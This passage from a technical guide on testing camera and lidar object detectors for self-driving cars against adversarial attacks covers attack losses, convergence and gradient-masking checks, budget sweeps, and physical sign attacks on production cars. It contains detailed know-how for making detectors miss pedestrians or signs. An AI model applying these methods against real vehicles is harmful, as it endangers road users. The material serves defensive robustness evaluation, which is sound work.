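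A restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the tester keeps the worst result for each object. If a single run has a 20% chance of hiding a particular pedestrian and the runs are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five runs will hide that pedestrian.

### Choosing a loss that matches the hazard

A classifier gives one answer per image, so the obvious loss is the error in that answer. A detector proposes many candidate boxes, and its training loss adds up the errors in all their scores and coordinates. If the tester uses this loss in PGD, the easiest way to raise it may be to make patches of background look like objects. DetecBench illustrates this with an image on which PGD causes the Deformable DETR detector to report objects that are not there, while blur and fog cause it to miss most of the real ones. An attack that adds false objects greatly lowers precision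 but may hardly change recall.

The tester therefore has to derive the loss from the hazard in the risk assessment.

| Hazard | Effect the attack should have on the candidates | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | Lower the confidence of every candidate on the pedestrian | Missed pedestrians |
| Car misreads a sign | Raise a wrong class above the right one | Signs with a wrong class |
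| Car misjudges where an object is | Move the box away from the true position | Position error |
| Car brakes for nothing | Raise the confidence of candidates on empty road | False tracks |

For the first hazard, a simple loss is

J = − Σ conf(b)

where the sum covers all candidates b whose IoU with the pedestrian's true box is at least 0.5. Raising J lowers their confidence, and once they have all dropped below the confidence threshold the detector has missed her. With the limit at 0.5, the attack can also succeed by sliding a box sideways until it no longer matches. If the claim is about people whom the detector does not report at all, the sum should include every candidate that touches her.

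The tester also has to decide whether to attack one pedestrian at a time. If the loss is summed over ten people in an image, the attack favours the changes that reduce the total fastest, and it may have little effect on the person who is hardest to hide from the detector. An attacker who wants the car to miss one particular person would use the whole attack budget on her. To get a worst-case figure, the tester has to run a separate attack for each pedestrian and allow each attack to alter the entire image.

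Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) show in *LipSSD* how much the choice of loss matters. They compare SSD, a standard single-pass detector, with LipSSD, a version that limits how strongly a change in the image can affect most of the network, under six attacks. Three of the attacks come from the TOG framework and aim to make objects vanish, fabricate new ones or mislabel them. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The L2 budget was 1 on KITTI, the street-scene dataset, and 3 on Pascal VOC, which contains everyday photographs.

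| Attack | SSD, KITTI | LipSSD, KITTI | LipSSD, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 76.8 | 56.6 |
| PGD on the class loss | 22.9 | 65.3 | 16.6 |
| PGD on the box loss | 27.5 | 70.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 20.9 | 73.6 | 25.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 21.1 | 74.0 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 32.7 | 75.9 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 34.8 | 76.4 | 52.0 |

If a plan required an mAP of at least 40 on Pascal VOC, LipSSD would pass under fabrication and mislabelling and fail under the other four attacks. The strongest attack also differs between detectors. On KITTI, DAG was the strongest attack against SSD, but it lowered LipSSD's score by only about three points, while PGD on the class loss lowered it by more than eleven. A team that chose its attack by testing on an older detector could easily pick one that is weak against the newer detector.

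False alarms and displaced boxes lower mAP just as missed objects do, so mAP alone cannot show whether the class loss hides objects better than the vanishing loss. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, therefore reports misses and false positives separately. Under its strongest patch, the detector missed 41% of the objects and reported about one false object per image. A vehicle test should also report them separately. The tester runs the loss that matches the hazard and at least one general loss, and counts the misses under each.

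Some losses are meaningless for some detectors. Lébé and colleagues give no results for DAG or mislabelling on LARD, a dataset whose only class is the airport runway, presumably because there is no second label to switch to. The lack of a second label may also help explain why Auto-PGD barely affected the stop-sign detector that Chen and colleagues tested. They had reduced that detector to a single class, and they mention this when discussing the attack's limited impact.

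Attacks on detection transformers need further changes. These models start from a small set of learned queries, each of which can become one object, and training matches the queries one-to-one with the true objects. As *Corrupting Attention* (2026) explains, they have no dense map of objectness scores and do not use non-maximum suppression, so an attack written for either has no target. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) adapted FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to DETR, the original detection transformer, and found it vulnerable to all three. The paper also describes a new attack that uses the losses DETR computes at its intermediate layers. A supplier that replaces a YOLO network with a transformer therefore has to review the attack code as well as repeat the test.

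### Other gradient attacks, and a comparison on nuScenes

FGSM is fast and mainly useful as a check on stronger attacks. Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, starting with large steps and reducing them when progress stalls, and keeps the best image found so far. Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks for classifiers, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Because AutoAttack was built for classifiers, a report that a detector "passed AutoAttack" should explain how the team adapted it.

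The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) replaces the usual classification loss with a margin, the gap between the raw scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. This helps when the model is very confident, because the usual loss is then almost flat. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) as optimizing one change against many targets at once, such as all the proposed boxes in an image.

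Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, ran three of these attacks on two detectors that estimate the 3D position of objects from camera images in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. One detector shares its name with the PGD attack, so they call it PGD-Det. The figures are mAP.

| Attack | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|
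| None | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| FGSM | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| C&W | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The paper gives the L∞ budget as ε = 5 without a unit. Its formula puts pixel values between 0 and 1, and on that scale a budget of 5 would allow any image. The paper presumably means 5 levels on a 0–255 scale, since it also varies the budget from 0 to 8, but another laboratory would have to guess the unit.

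For FCOS3D, the attacks rank in the expected order. For PGD-Det, a tester who ran only PGD would report that the detector keeps 62% of its clean mAP, but under C&W it keeps less than 9%. Li and colleagues describe the PGD attack as less effective on this detector and explore its settings further. An assessor should go further and reject the PGD mAP of 19.6 as a measure of robustness, because single-step FGSM did nearly twice as much damage.

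### How many steps are enough

The tester plots recall against the number of attack steps to check whether the attack has converged. In an invented example, recall under attack is 84% after 10 steps, 79% after 20, 77% after 40 and 76.5% after 80. If the detector needs at least 80% recall to pass, it passes at 10 steps and fails at 20. Recall levels off only between 40 and 80 steps, where it falls by 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that further steps would change little.

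DetecBench contains such curves for its detectors, from 0 to 20 steps. The budget is 8 levels, and the step size is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 levels. The attacks appear to level off after about 10 steps. At that step size, a pixel value needs seven steps to cross the whole permitted range, so an earlier plateau would have been surprising. With steps of half a level, it would need 32. The number of steps that is enough therefore depends on the step size, and a test plan cannot copy the number alone.

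The benchmark uses 20 attack steps, partly because it is meant to rank models. If the attack is somewhat too weak against all of them by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same. A pass/fail test compares an absolute figure with a threshold, so the same weakness can change the result.

In the benchmark's segmentation tests, Mask2Former, a model that labels every pixel, at first looked slightly more robust than its competitors under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels. The benchmark's developers then attacked it again with 40 steps and a budget of only 2 levels. Its score fell to 0.35%, below the 3.8% of SegFormer, a competing model, and they concluded that Mask2Former was "merely harder to attack". Every image within 2 levels of the original is also within 8, so the true worst-case score at 8 levels cannot be higher than 0.35%. Any higher score in the first test means that the 20-step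 attack failed to find the worst-case images.

Lébé and colleagues chose their step counts (40 for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG) so that every attack used its full budget on every model. This is a sensible minimum, because an attack that stops short of the budget's limit would probably get stronger with more steps. But an attack that reaches the limit has not necessarily found the worst perturbation there.

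### Sanity checks

A curve can also go flat because the attack is stuck. Four further comparisons help to detect this. Most go back to Carlini and colleagues and to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and all rest on the idea that an attacker with more freedom or more information should never do worse.

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM because it can recalculate the gradient after each of many small steps, whereas FGSM takes one step to the edge of the attack budget using the gradient at the clean image. If FGSM does more damage, the PGD steps may be too short or too few, or the gradient near the image may point in the wrong direction. The PGD-Det results fail this check. Li and colleagues report using ten iterations but don't give a step size. They found that adding iterations made PGD more damaging, so the attack had probably not converged.

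As discussed under attacker knowledge, a white-box attack should beat a transferred one. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies this check to EMS-YOLO, a detector whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses. A neuron that either fires or does not has no useful slope, so the gradients might be misleading. Transferred attacks had almost no effect, while direct gradient attacks had a severe one that changed steadily in one direction from ten-step PGD to 100-step Auto-PGD. The paper concludes from these results that the gradients are informative.

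Beating a transfer attack is reasonable evidence that a white-box attack is strong enough, but only if the transfer attack uses a surrogate known to transfer to the detector under test. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* found that attacks transfer well between variants of DETR but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. A tester who checks a convolutional detector against a transformer surrogate will therefore nearly always see the white-box attack win, even if it is weak. *Fluently Lying* leaves query attacks and the full AutoAttack ensemble to future work.

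With an unlimited budget, recall should fall to about zero, because the attacker could replace the street with a uniform grey image, in which there is nobody to detect. If recall stays at 30%, the attack is missing changes that certainly exist. The tester has to enlarge the steps along with the budget, since at 2 levels per step a pixel needs 128 steps to get from black to white. Recall should also never rise as the budget grows, which the tester can check in the results of the budget sweep.

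An attack should cause more errors than random noise of the same size. For an L∞ budget of 8, a fair comparison moves each value up or down by 8 levels at random. Gaussian noise has no fixed maximum, so a few values may change by far more than the budget allows. If the random noise hides 6% of the pedestrians and PGD hides 5%, the attack's directions are no better than chance. As reported earlier, the stop-sign results of Chen and colleagues fail this check by 26 percentage points, although the two attacks may not have had equal budgets.

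Passing all the checks doesn't prove that an attack has found the worst case. For example, PGD on the wrong loss can converge and beat both FGSM and noise by making the model detect many cars that aren't there, while the model still detects the pedestrian correctly.

### Gradient masking

When a check fails although the settings look right, the likely cause is gradient masking, where part of the system hides the slope without making the model robust. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no slope or give an incorrect one. Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network, which make each calculation give a different direction. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

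Suppose the software rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before passing it to the network. A value of 120 stays at 120 if the attacker adds 3 but becomes 128 if the attacker adds 5, so the attacker can still change the network's input. However, the rounding function is flat except at the jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by this zero. Each PGD step uses the sign of the resulting gradient, which is also zero, so PGD never moves from its random start and the reported "recall under attack" only measures recall under random noise.

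Non-maximum suppression causes a similar problem inside an ordinary detector. For example, two overlapping candidates on a pedestrian might have confidences of 0.90 and 0.88. The software keeps the first and deletes the second. If the tester computes the loss from the final output, only the first candidate receives a gradient, and PGD lowers its confidence to 0.85. The software then keeps the second candidate instead, still at 0.88, and the pedestrian is still detected. The confidence threshold causes a further problem. If the threshold is 0.3, a candidate that drops to 0.29 no longer contributes to the loss, so the next step can raise it above 0.3 again without the loss accounting for the change.

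The remedy is to compute the loss from all the candidates before suppression, as the sum above does, and to count hits and misses from the final output. For rounding, the tester runs the detector with the real rounding in place but computes the slope as if rounding changed nothing. For random operations, averaging the slope over many draws usually gives a usable direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* developed techniques of this kind for all three causes and broke seven of the nine defences that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. Even a detector with no defence can mask its gradients through its own image processing.

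The network in the car may also run in 8-bit integer arithmetic, which gives no usable gradients. The tester can then compute the attack on the original floating-point version, which is technically a transfer attack from a very close surrogate. The tester still has to run the attacked images through the build that the car uses, because its recall may differ from that of the floating-point version.

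### A specification that another laboratory can repeat

A plan that specifies only "PGD, ε = 8" leaves most of the decisions in this section to whoever runs the test. The example below fills in the procedure field for the pedestrian detector in the sample plan. Its values are a starting point, and the tester may need to raise them to meet the convergence rule.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Build 4.2 with checksums; floating-point version for gradients, vehicle build for scoring |
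| Budget | L∞, 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, applied to the camera image before scaling |
| Target | One pedestrian per attack; the whole image may change |
| Main loss | Sum of confidences of all candidates with IoU of at least 0.5, before suppression |
| Second loss | The detector's classification loss |
| Main attack | PGD, 100 steps of 1 level, uniform random start, 5 restarts |
| Other attacks | FGSM with one step of 8 levels; Auto-PGD with 100 steps |
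| Operations without a slope | Listed by name, with the substitute used for each |
| Selection | Pedestrian counts as missed if any step, restart or attack hides her |
| Rounding | Attacked image rounded to whole levels before scoring |
| Scoring | Confidence 0.3, duplicate overlap 0.4, matching IoU 0.5 |
| Convergence | Double the steps until recall falls by less than 1 percentage point in every distance band |
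| Sanity checks | Results for noise, transfer and unlimited budget, with their settings |
| Software | Attack library and version, own changes to it, random seeds |

Units need care even when the plan states every number. A sample configuration in the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a step size of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A laboratory that read both on the 0 to 255 scale would change each pixel value by at most 0.2 in 20 steps, although the budget allows 8.

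Rounding matters most when the attack budget is small. Lébé and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 1 in KITTI images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. An attack that spread this change evenly would alter each value by about 0.14 levels, and saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase it. Two laboratories could run the same attack and get completely different results because only one saved the images to disk first.

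The software entry is there because two programs with the same name do not always perform the same attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified implementations among the causes of misleading robustness results, along with mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. Its tool, AttackBench, runs implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close to optimal they come. A team can use this ranking to choose its library, but should still run the sanity checks on its own detector. *GraphRectify* sets a good example by calling one of its attacks "APGD-style", because the code is the paper's own adaptation and not the standard AutoAttack version.

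With 3,000 pedestrians, the main attack on the main loss takes 1.5 million gradient calculations, or about 21 hours at 20 a second, and the convergence rule at least doubles that. If this takes too long, the team should attack fewer pedestrians rather than shorten the attack. Lébé and colleagues did this on LARD, attacking 1,000 randomly selected images out of roughly 52,000. The team can calculate how much uncertainty a smaller sample adds to the recall figure, but nobody can calculate how much a shortened attack has missed.

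The first laboratory should also hand over the attacked images. The second laboratory can score them within minutes and check whether the two agree on what counts as a miss. If they do, the second laboratory reruns the attack from the specification, and any remaining difference in recall must come from the attack's search.

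## Sweeping the attack budget

The example procedure attacks the pedestrian detector at a single budget of 8 levels per pixel value. If recall at that budget is 82%, a weaker attacker cannot push it lower, but an attacker with 10 levels might push it to 30%. If recall is 20%, the detector may have failed at 7 levels or already at 1. To find out, the tester repeats the attack at a series of budgets and plots recall against the budget.

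### Curves that cross

Testers who compare models at only one attack budget can also pick the wrong one. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The images were 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got wrong.

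| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus training on attacked images | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

At an attack budget of 1/255, the first classifier is the best of the four, 16 percentage points ahead of the fourth. At 8/255 it is the worst, though practically tied with the fourth.

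Testing at two or three budgets doesn't fully solve this. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate lists of budgets, someone could construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one does better at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Rankings of real models are less erratic than this worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 30 defended classifiers at a range of budgets. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L∞, however, they observed only one pair whose curves crossed above the budget that benchmarks normally use.

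Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed measuring at the design stage how far a classifier's performance degrades under attack. They intended the method for spam filtering, biometric authentication and intrusion detection. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, calls the plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), by Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, calls a similar plot a robustness curve. Some papers plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise where others fall.

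### Running the sweep

The tester uses the same norm, pixel scale, pedestrians, loss and operating point throughout the sweep, and changes only the budget and the step size.

The sweep starts at a budget of zero, where the attack software should return the clean images unchanged and recall should match the clean recall from ordinary validation. If it doesn't, the software is probably damaging the images, for example by swapping the colour channels, and that damage would affect every later point on the curve.

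From there the budgets can double: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 levels. If recall falls by more than about 10 percentage points between two neighbouring budgets, the tester adds budgets between them. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. For an L∞ budget on the whole image, 128 levels is a natural end because it lets the attacker turn any image into the uniform grey one from the unlimited-budget check.

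In *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, the sweep stops much earlier, at an L∞ budget of 20/255. Accuracy under PGD falls gradually from 68% at 8/255 to 59% at 20/255. These points alone do not show whether the model is robust or the attack is failing. The attack did not take the defence into account, and the paper treats the figures as an upper bound on robustness.

The step size has to grow with the budget, as in the unlimited-budget check. The example procedure uses 100 steps of 1 level at a budget of 8, so the tester can keep the same ratio:

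α = ε / 8

The tester also repeats the convergence check at each budget, because a number of steps that is enough at 8 levels may be too few at 32. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the number of attack steps in a separate curve. A test plan should also keep the budget separate from the number of steps, since the budget limits the attacker and the number of steps reflects the tester's effort.

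If recall rises anywhere along the curve, the test is at fault, because a larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows. For ε₁ < ε₂,

worst-case recall (ε₁) ≥ worst-case recall (ε₂)

If the attack leaves 71% recall at a budget of 4 levels but 75% at 8, the search at 8 levels missed the images found at 4, which are also within the larger budget. Counting a pedestrian as missed at 8 levels if the attack hid them at any smaller budget would correct the figure to 71% or less. The attack itself would still be too weak at 8 levels, and probably at 16 too, so the report should also give the uncorrected curve.

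The main attack on 3,000 pedestrians takes about 21 hours at one budget, so a full sweep of eight budgets would take a week. The team can instead attack all 3,000 at the budget used for the verdict and a fixed random sample of 300 at the other seven, which adds about 15 hours. It can also stop early if a build falls below the threshold under an attack that uses little computing, because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, more computing can only lower the curve. A build that stays above the threshold still has to be tested with the full attack.

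They avoid separate runs altogether by using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Applied to pedestrians, with d as the smallest change found that hides a given person and zero for anyone the detector misses anyway, a single set of runs gives the whole curve:

recall (ε) = pedestrians with d > ε / all pedestrians

The formula counts in a way that prevents this curve from ever rising, so the tester cannot use rising recall as a check and has to rely on the other sanity checks. Scionis and colleagues also tested only classifiers, using attacks that need gradients, and they warn that their method does not properly evaluate defences that hide the gradient.

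### Choosing the decision budget

The sweep can run up to 128 levels, but the team decides pass or fail at a single value, the decision budget. The team derives this budget from the attacker described in the risk assessment and signs off on it, together with the recall threshold, before running the first attack. If the team chose the budget after seeing the curve, it could set it just below the point where recall collapses.

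For an attacker who alters camera images inside the vehicle, the attack budget must be based on whatever would block or expose a larger change. For example, if a monitor compares two cameras and raises an alarm when matching pixels differ by more than 12 levels, an attacker who controls one camera can change each pixel by at most 12 levels without risking the alarm. Often the vehicle has no such monitor, and an attacker with that access could replace the entire image. The plan should then state that the budget is only a basis for comparing builds.

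Researchers usually keep changes small so that the correct answer stays the same, and often so that people hardly notice them. Nobody in the car watches the detector's input, so a noticeable change can still succeed. But the pedestrian must remain recognizable, or a miss isn't evidence of a weakness in the detector. The team can check this by giving attacked images to the people who label the test data. If they no longer mark the pedestrian, the budget is too large for those images. The largest usable budget depends on the light. At dusk, a person in dark clothes may differ from the road behind her by only 8 levels, and an attacker with that budget could erase her completely. The example claim covers only daylight, where the contrast is usually higher.

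None of this is a reason to choose 8/255 in particular. Risse and colleagues found that researchers had settled on customary thresholds for each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for these thresholds. Scionis and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A 640 by 640 camera image has 400 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so 8/255 allows a total change of about 35 in the L2 norm, compared with 1.7 for CIFAR-10. A supplier may use 8/255 to compare its detector with published ones, but has to justify it separately as a limit on what an attacker of this vehicle can do.

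A team might also want a smaller budget because every model fails at the usual one. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found 8/255 "simply too strong" for analyzing how segmentation models differ, because nearly all of them failed completely. That is a good reason to rank models at 2/255, but not to lower the decision budget. If a real attacker can make changes of 8 levels, the correct verdict is that all the models fail.

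At some attack budgets, no model can classify every image correctly. Risse and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are. For German traffic signs, the two closest images from different classes differed by 0.07 in the L∞ norm on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 levels of an 8-bit pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 9 levels could turn both into the same image, halfway between them. A classifier would then give both the same label, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Most signs are further apart than this pair, so high accuracy at 9 levels remains possible, but no model could meet a test plan that requires 100% at that budget.

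Suppliers may also train for the announced budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models bent at about the training budget, and they interpret this as a possible sign of overfitting to it. A detector trained this way could pass at 8 levels and fail at 9. To guard against this, the plan can add a second, lower threshold at a larger budget, such as 60% recall at 12 levels.

### One number, several scales

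Alagarswamy and colleagues gave the PGD budget in their sign audit as 0.3, without stating the norm or pixel scale. Even if the norm was L∞, a budget of 0.3 could allow very different attacks depending on the pixel scale.

| Scale of the pixel values | 0.3 in levels of 0 to 255 | Compared with a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 76.5 | Nearly ten times as large |
| −1 to 1 | 38 | Nearly five times as large |
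| Standardized, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.25 | 19 | More than twice as large |
| 0 to 255 | 0.3 | Disappears when the image is saved |

Robustness at the budget in the first row is "not possible" for German traffic signs, going by the distances Risse and colleagues measured, so the model's 21% accuracy would reflect the budget more than the model. On the last reading, the same 21% would mean that changes too small to store in an ordinary image file can defeat the classifier.

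*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes the norm, the budget and the number of steps in the name of its measure, which prevents some of this confusion. It still writes 8 for 8/255, so the reader has to know the scale. The budget entry in the example procedure states the scale to avoid this problem.

The tester can also measure the budget after the attack, using software that subtracts each clean original from its saved attacked image and prints the largest difference in levels. At a budget of 8, this difference should be 8 for nearly every image and never more. A difference of 0 or 77 indicates a unit error.

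### Three ways to read one sweep

The following sweep is invented. Two pedestrian detectors face the same attack, the decision budget is 8/255 and the recall threshold is 80%.

| Budget | Recall, model A | Recall, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92% |
| 1/255 | 97% | 91% |
| 2/255 | 96% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 88% |
| 8/255 | 88% | 84% |
| 16/255 | 40% | 76% |

At the decision budget both models pass, and A is better by four percentage points.

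For the budget at which recall crosses the threshold, the tester draws a straight line between the neighbouring measurements. Model A drops 48 points between 8 and 16 levels and reaches 80% after the first 8 of them:

8 + 8 × (88 − 80) / (88 − 40) = 9.3 levels

The same calculation gives 12 levels for B, so B is now ahead. The straight line is a rough guess for A, whose recall might hold until 14 levels or collapse at 9. The tester should therefore run the attack at 10, 12 and 14 levels before quoting a crossing point.

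The area under the curve combines the recalls at all the budgets into one number. For each pair of neighbouring budgets, the tester multiplies the average of the two recalls by the difference between the budgets. The tester then adds up these products and divides by the full range of budgets to get the mean recall over the sweep.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 8/255 | 88% | 84% | A |
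| Budget at which recall reaches 80% | 9.3/255 | 12/255 | B |
| Mean recall from 0 to 16/255 | 78.8% | 84.0% | B |
| Mean recall from 0 to 8/255 | 93.5% | 88.0% | A |

The last two rows use the same measure and data, but the winner depends on where the range ends. Scionis and colleagues reduce this problem by integrating every model's results up to the same budget, at which even the best result on every image has failed. They then divide each model's area by the area of an imaginary model that combines the group's best results. This ranks the models without a chosen budget, but a model's score depends on which others are in the group. They also caution that the area does not show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes.

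A verdict should therefore use recall at the decision budget. The area also includes B's recall at 16 levels, which may be more than the attacker can achieve. The crossing point is useful when the team is unsure of its decision budget. If the risk assessment supports anything from 8 to 11 levels, B is the safer choice, because A's recall may already be below 80% at 10. But in ordinary driving, with no attack, B misses 8% of pedestrians, compared with 2% for A.

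### The LipSSD curve

Lébé and colleagues swept the attack budget for object detectors on KITTI street scenes, using TOG's vanishing attack. They tested the standard SSD, their more robust LipSSD, and SLipSSD, a variant that gives up some of LipSSD's protection for better performance on unattacked images. The budgets are L2 norms on pixel values from 0 to 1. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which does not translate directly into recall.

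| L2 budget | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |

At a budget of 1, SLipSSD scores 0.4 points higher than LipSSD, and a buyer would probably prefer it for its better clean score. At a budget of 3, it scores almost 22 points lower. Lébé and colleagues explain that SLipSSD loses more under attack even at the smaller budget but starts from a higher score.

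Under PGD on the box loss, LipSSD's score falls from 70.4 at a budget of 1 to 48.9 at a budget of 3, and SSD's falls from 27.5 to 7.0 over the same range. SSD's score comes close to zero under both attacks, as it should in a complete sweep. LipSSD still has most of its score at a budget of 3, so these figures do not show the budget at which it fails.

The budgets are also much smaller than they look. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an L2 budget of 3 can turn three pixels from black to white, or change every value by about 0.4 on the 0–255 scale. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 change of about 56, so a supplier cannot cite the LipSSD curve as evidence of robustness at 8/255.

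### Patches, lidar points and queries

Other attacks need a different horizontal axis. For a patch, a practical choice is the share of the object's area it covers in the image. If a pedestrian's bounding box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, its area is 4,000 pixels, so a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 10%. As the car approaches, the pedestrian and the patch grow together in the image, so the share stays the same, whereas a budget in pixels would change in every frame. The tester might use 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, placing each patch within the area covered by the next larger one. A large patch hides part of the person whatever is printed on it, so the tester runs a second sweep with plain grey patches. If recall at 20% coverage is 55% with the attack pattern and 85% with grey, the pattern accounts for 30 percentage points of the drop in recall.

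Lidar tests need two budget axes, because adding points and removing them are different attacks. For removal, the share of an object's points removed is again more useful than the count. The number of laser points on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian with 400 points at 10 metres has about 25 at 40 metres. Removing 20 points is therefore a 5% loss at 10 metres but an 80% loss at 40 metres. For injection, the count per scan is the better measure, since the attacker's equipment limits how many false points it can produce. If the attack aims to make the car brake for nothing, the vertical axis shows confirmed false tracks, and a fall in their number as the budget grows is the sign of a faulty test.

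A query attack has two budgets, the size of the change and the number of inputs submitted. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, varies them separately. The Parsimonious Attack, which uses the model's scores, succeeded on 27% of images when the change was limited to 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255. A test plan for query attacks therefore needs a small grid, for example 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries at each of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The plan should mark one cell in advance as the decision budget.

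Label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack do not fit this grid directly, because the size of the change is a result of the attack rather than a limit set beforehand. The tester can stop them after a fixed number of queries, record the remaining change for each object, and count an object as hidden if that change is within the budget.

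## Physical and sensor tests

The attacks in the budget sweep edit image files. A roadside attacker has to change something the camera photographs, so recall measured on edited files may be higher or lower than recall under a roadside attack. A plan whose claim covers stickers, altered signs or sensor interference therefore needs tests with real objects and real sensors.

### Why digital results do not carry over

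An attack pattern loses strength between the digital file and the detector. Printers reproduce extreme colours poorly, so *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of altered traffic signs, keeps its patterns between levels 32 and 223 of 255. Distance also removes detail. Suppose a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. A sign 60 cm wide fills about 66 pixels at 10 metres and 22 at 30 metres, and scaling the image to 640 pixels wide halves both figures. At 30 metres each pixel then covers more than 5 cm of the sign, so finer detail blurs together. An oblique view squeezes the pattern, sun and shadow change its contrast, and the camera adjusts exposure and colour before the detector receives the image. If the attack still makes the detector miss the sign in some frames, the tracker may fill in the missing detections.

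The roadside attacker also has an advantage, because a sticker isn't limited to small pixel changes. Black ink on a white sign can change a pixel value by up to 255 levels, about 32 times the common budget of 8. A detector's recall at 8/255, whether 90% or near zero, may therefore not predict how well it withstands the stickers testers print.

In 2018, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. Shen and colleagues recall a paper from the previous year that saw "no need to worry" about adversarial examples for object detection in autonomous vehicles.

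### Expectation over transformation

Testers use expectation over transformation (EOT) to find patterns that survive these changes. The software draws many random versions of the scene, with the sign nearer or farther, turned, brighter or darker, and averages the loss over them:

J_EOT(δ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ J(θ, tᵢ(x, δ), y)

Here δ is the pattern, N is the number of draws, and tᵢ is a random transformation that places the pattern in the scene x and then alters the view. As in PGD, each step changes the pattern in the direction that raises the loss, but the loss is averaged over the N draws. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint has a low average loss, so the search moves towards patterns that work from many.

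The plan must state the range of every transformation. If the tester samples distances only between 5 and 15 metres, the pattern may be useless at 25 metres, and high recall there would reflect the tester's settings more than the detector's robustness. The ranges should match the conditions of the physical test. Before printing the pattern, the tester can also check it on sampled transformations that the search did not use.

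EOT cannot replace the physical test, because its transformations only approximate the printer, the weather and the camera. If a pattern hides a sign in 90% of the simulated views but 40% of the real ones, the simulation probably omits something important. The tester should correct the simulation and repeat the attack before concluding that the detector is robust.

### Attacks on production cars

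*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. It reports signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, but success on one car does not show how many others have the same weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They generated patterns for three published sign-hiding attacks, using two surrogate models for each, and transferred the patterns to the cars. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The team drove every combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the car displayed the sign. All cars recognized the clean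 signs on every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

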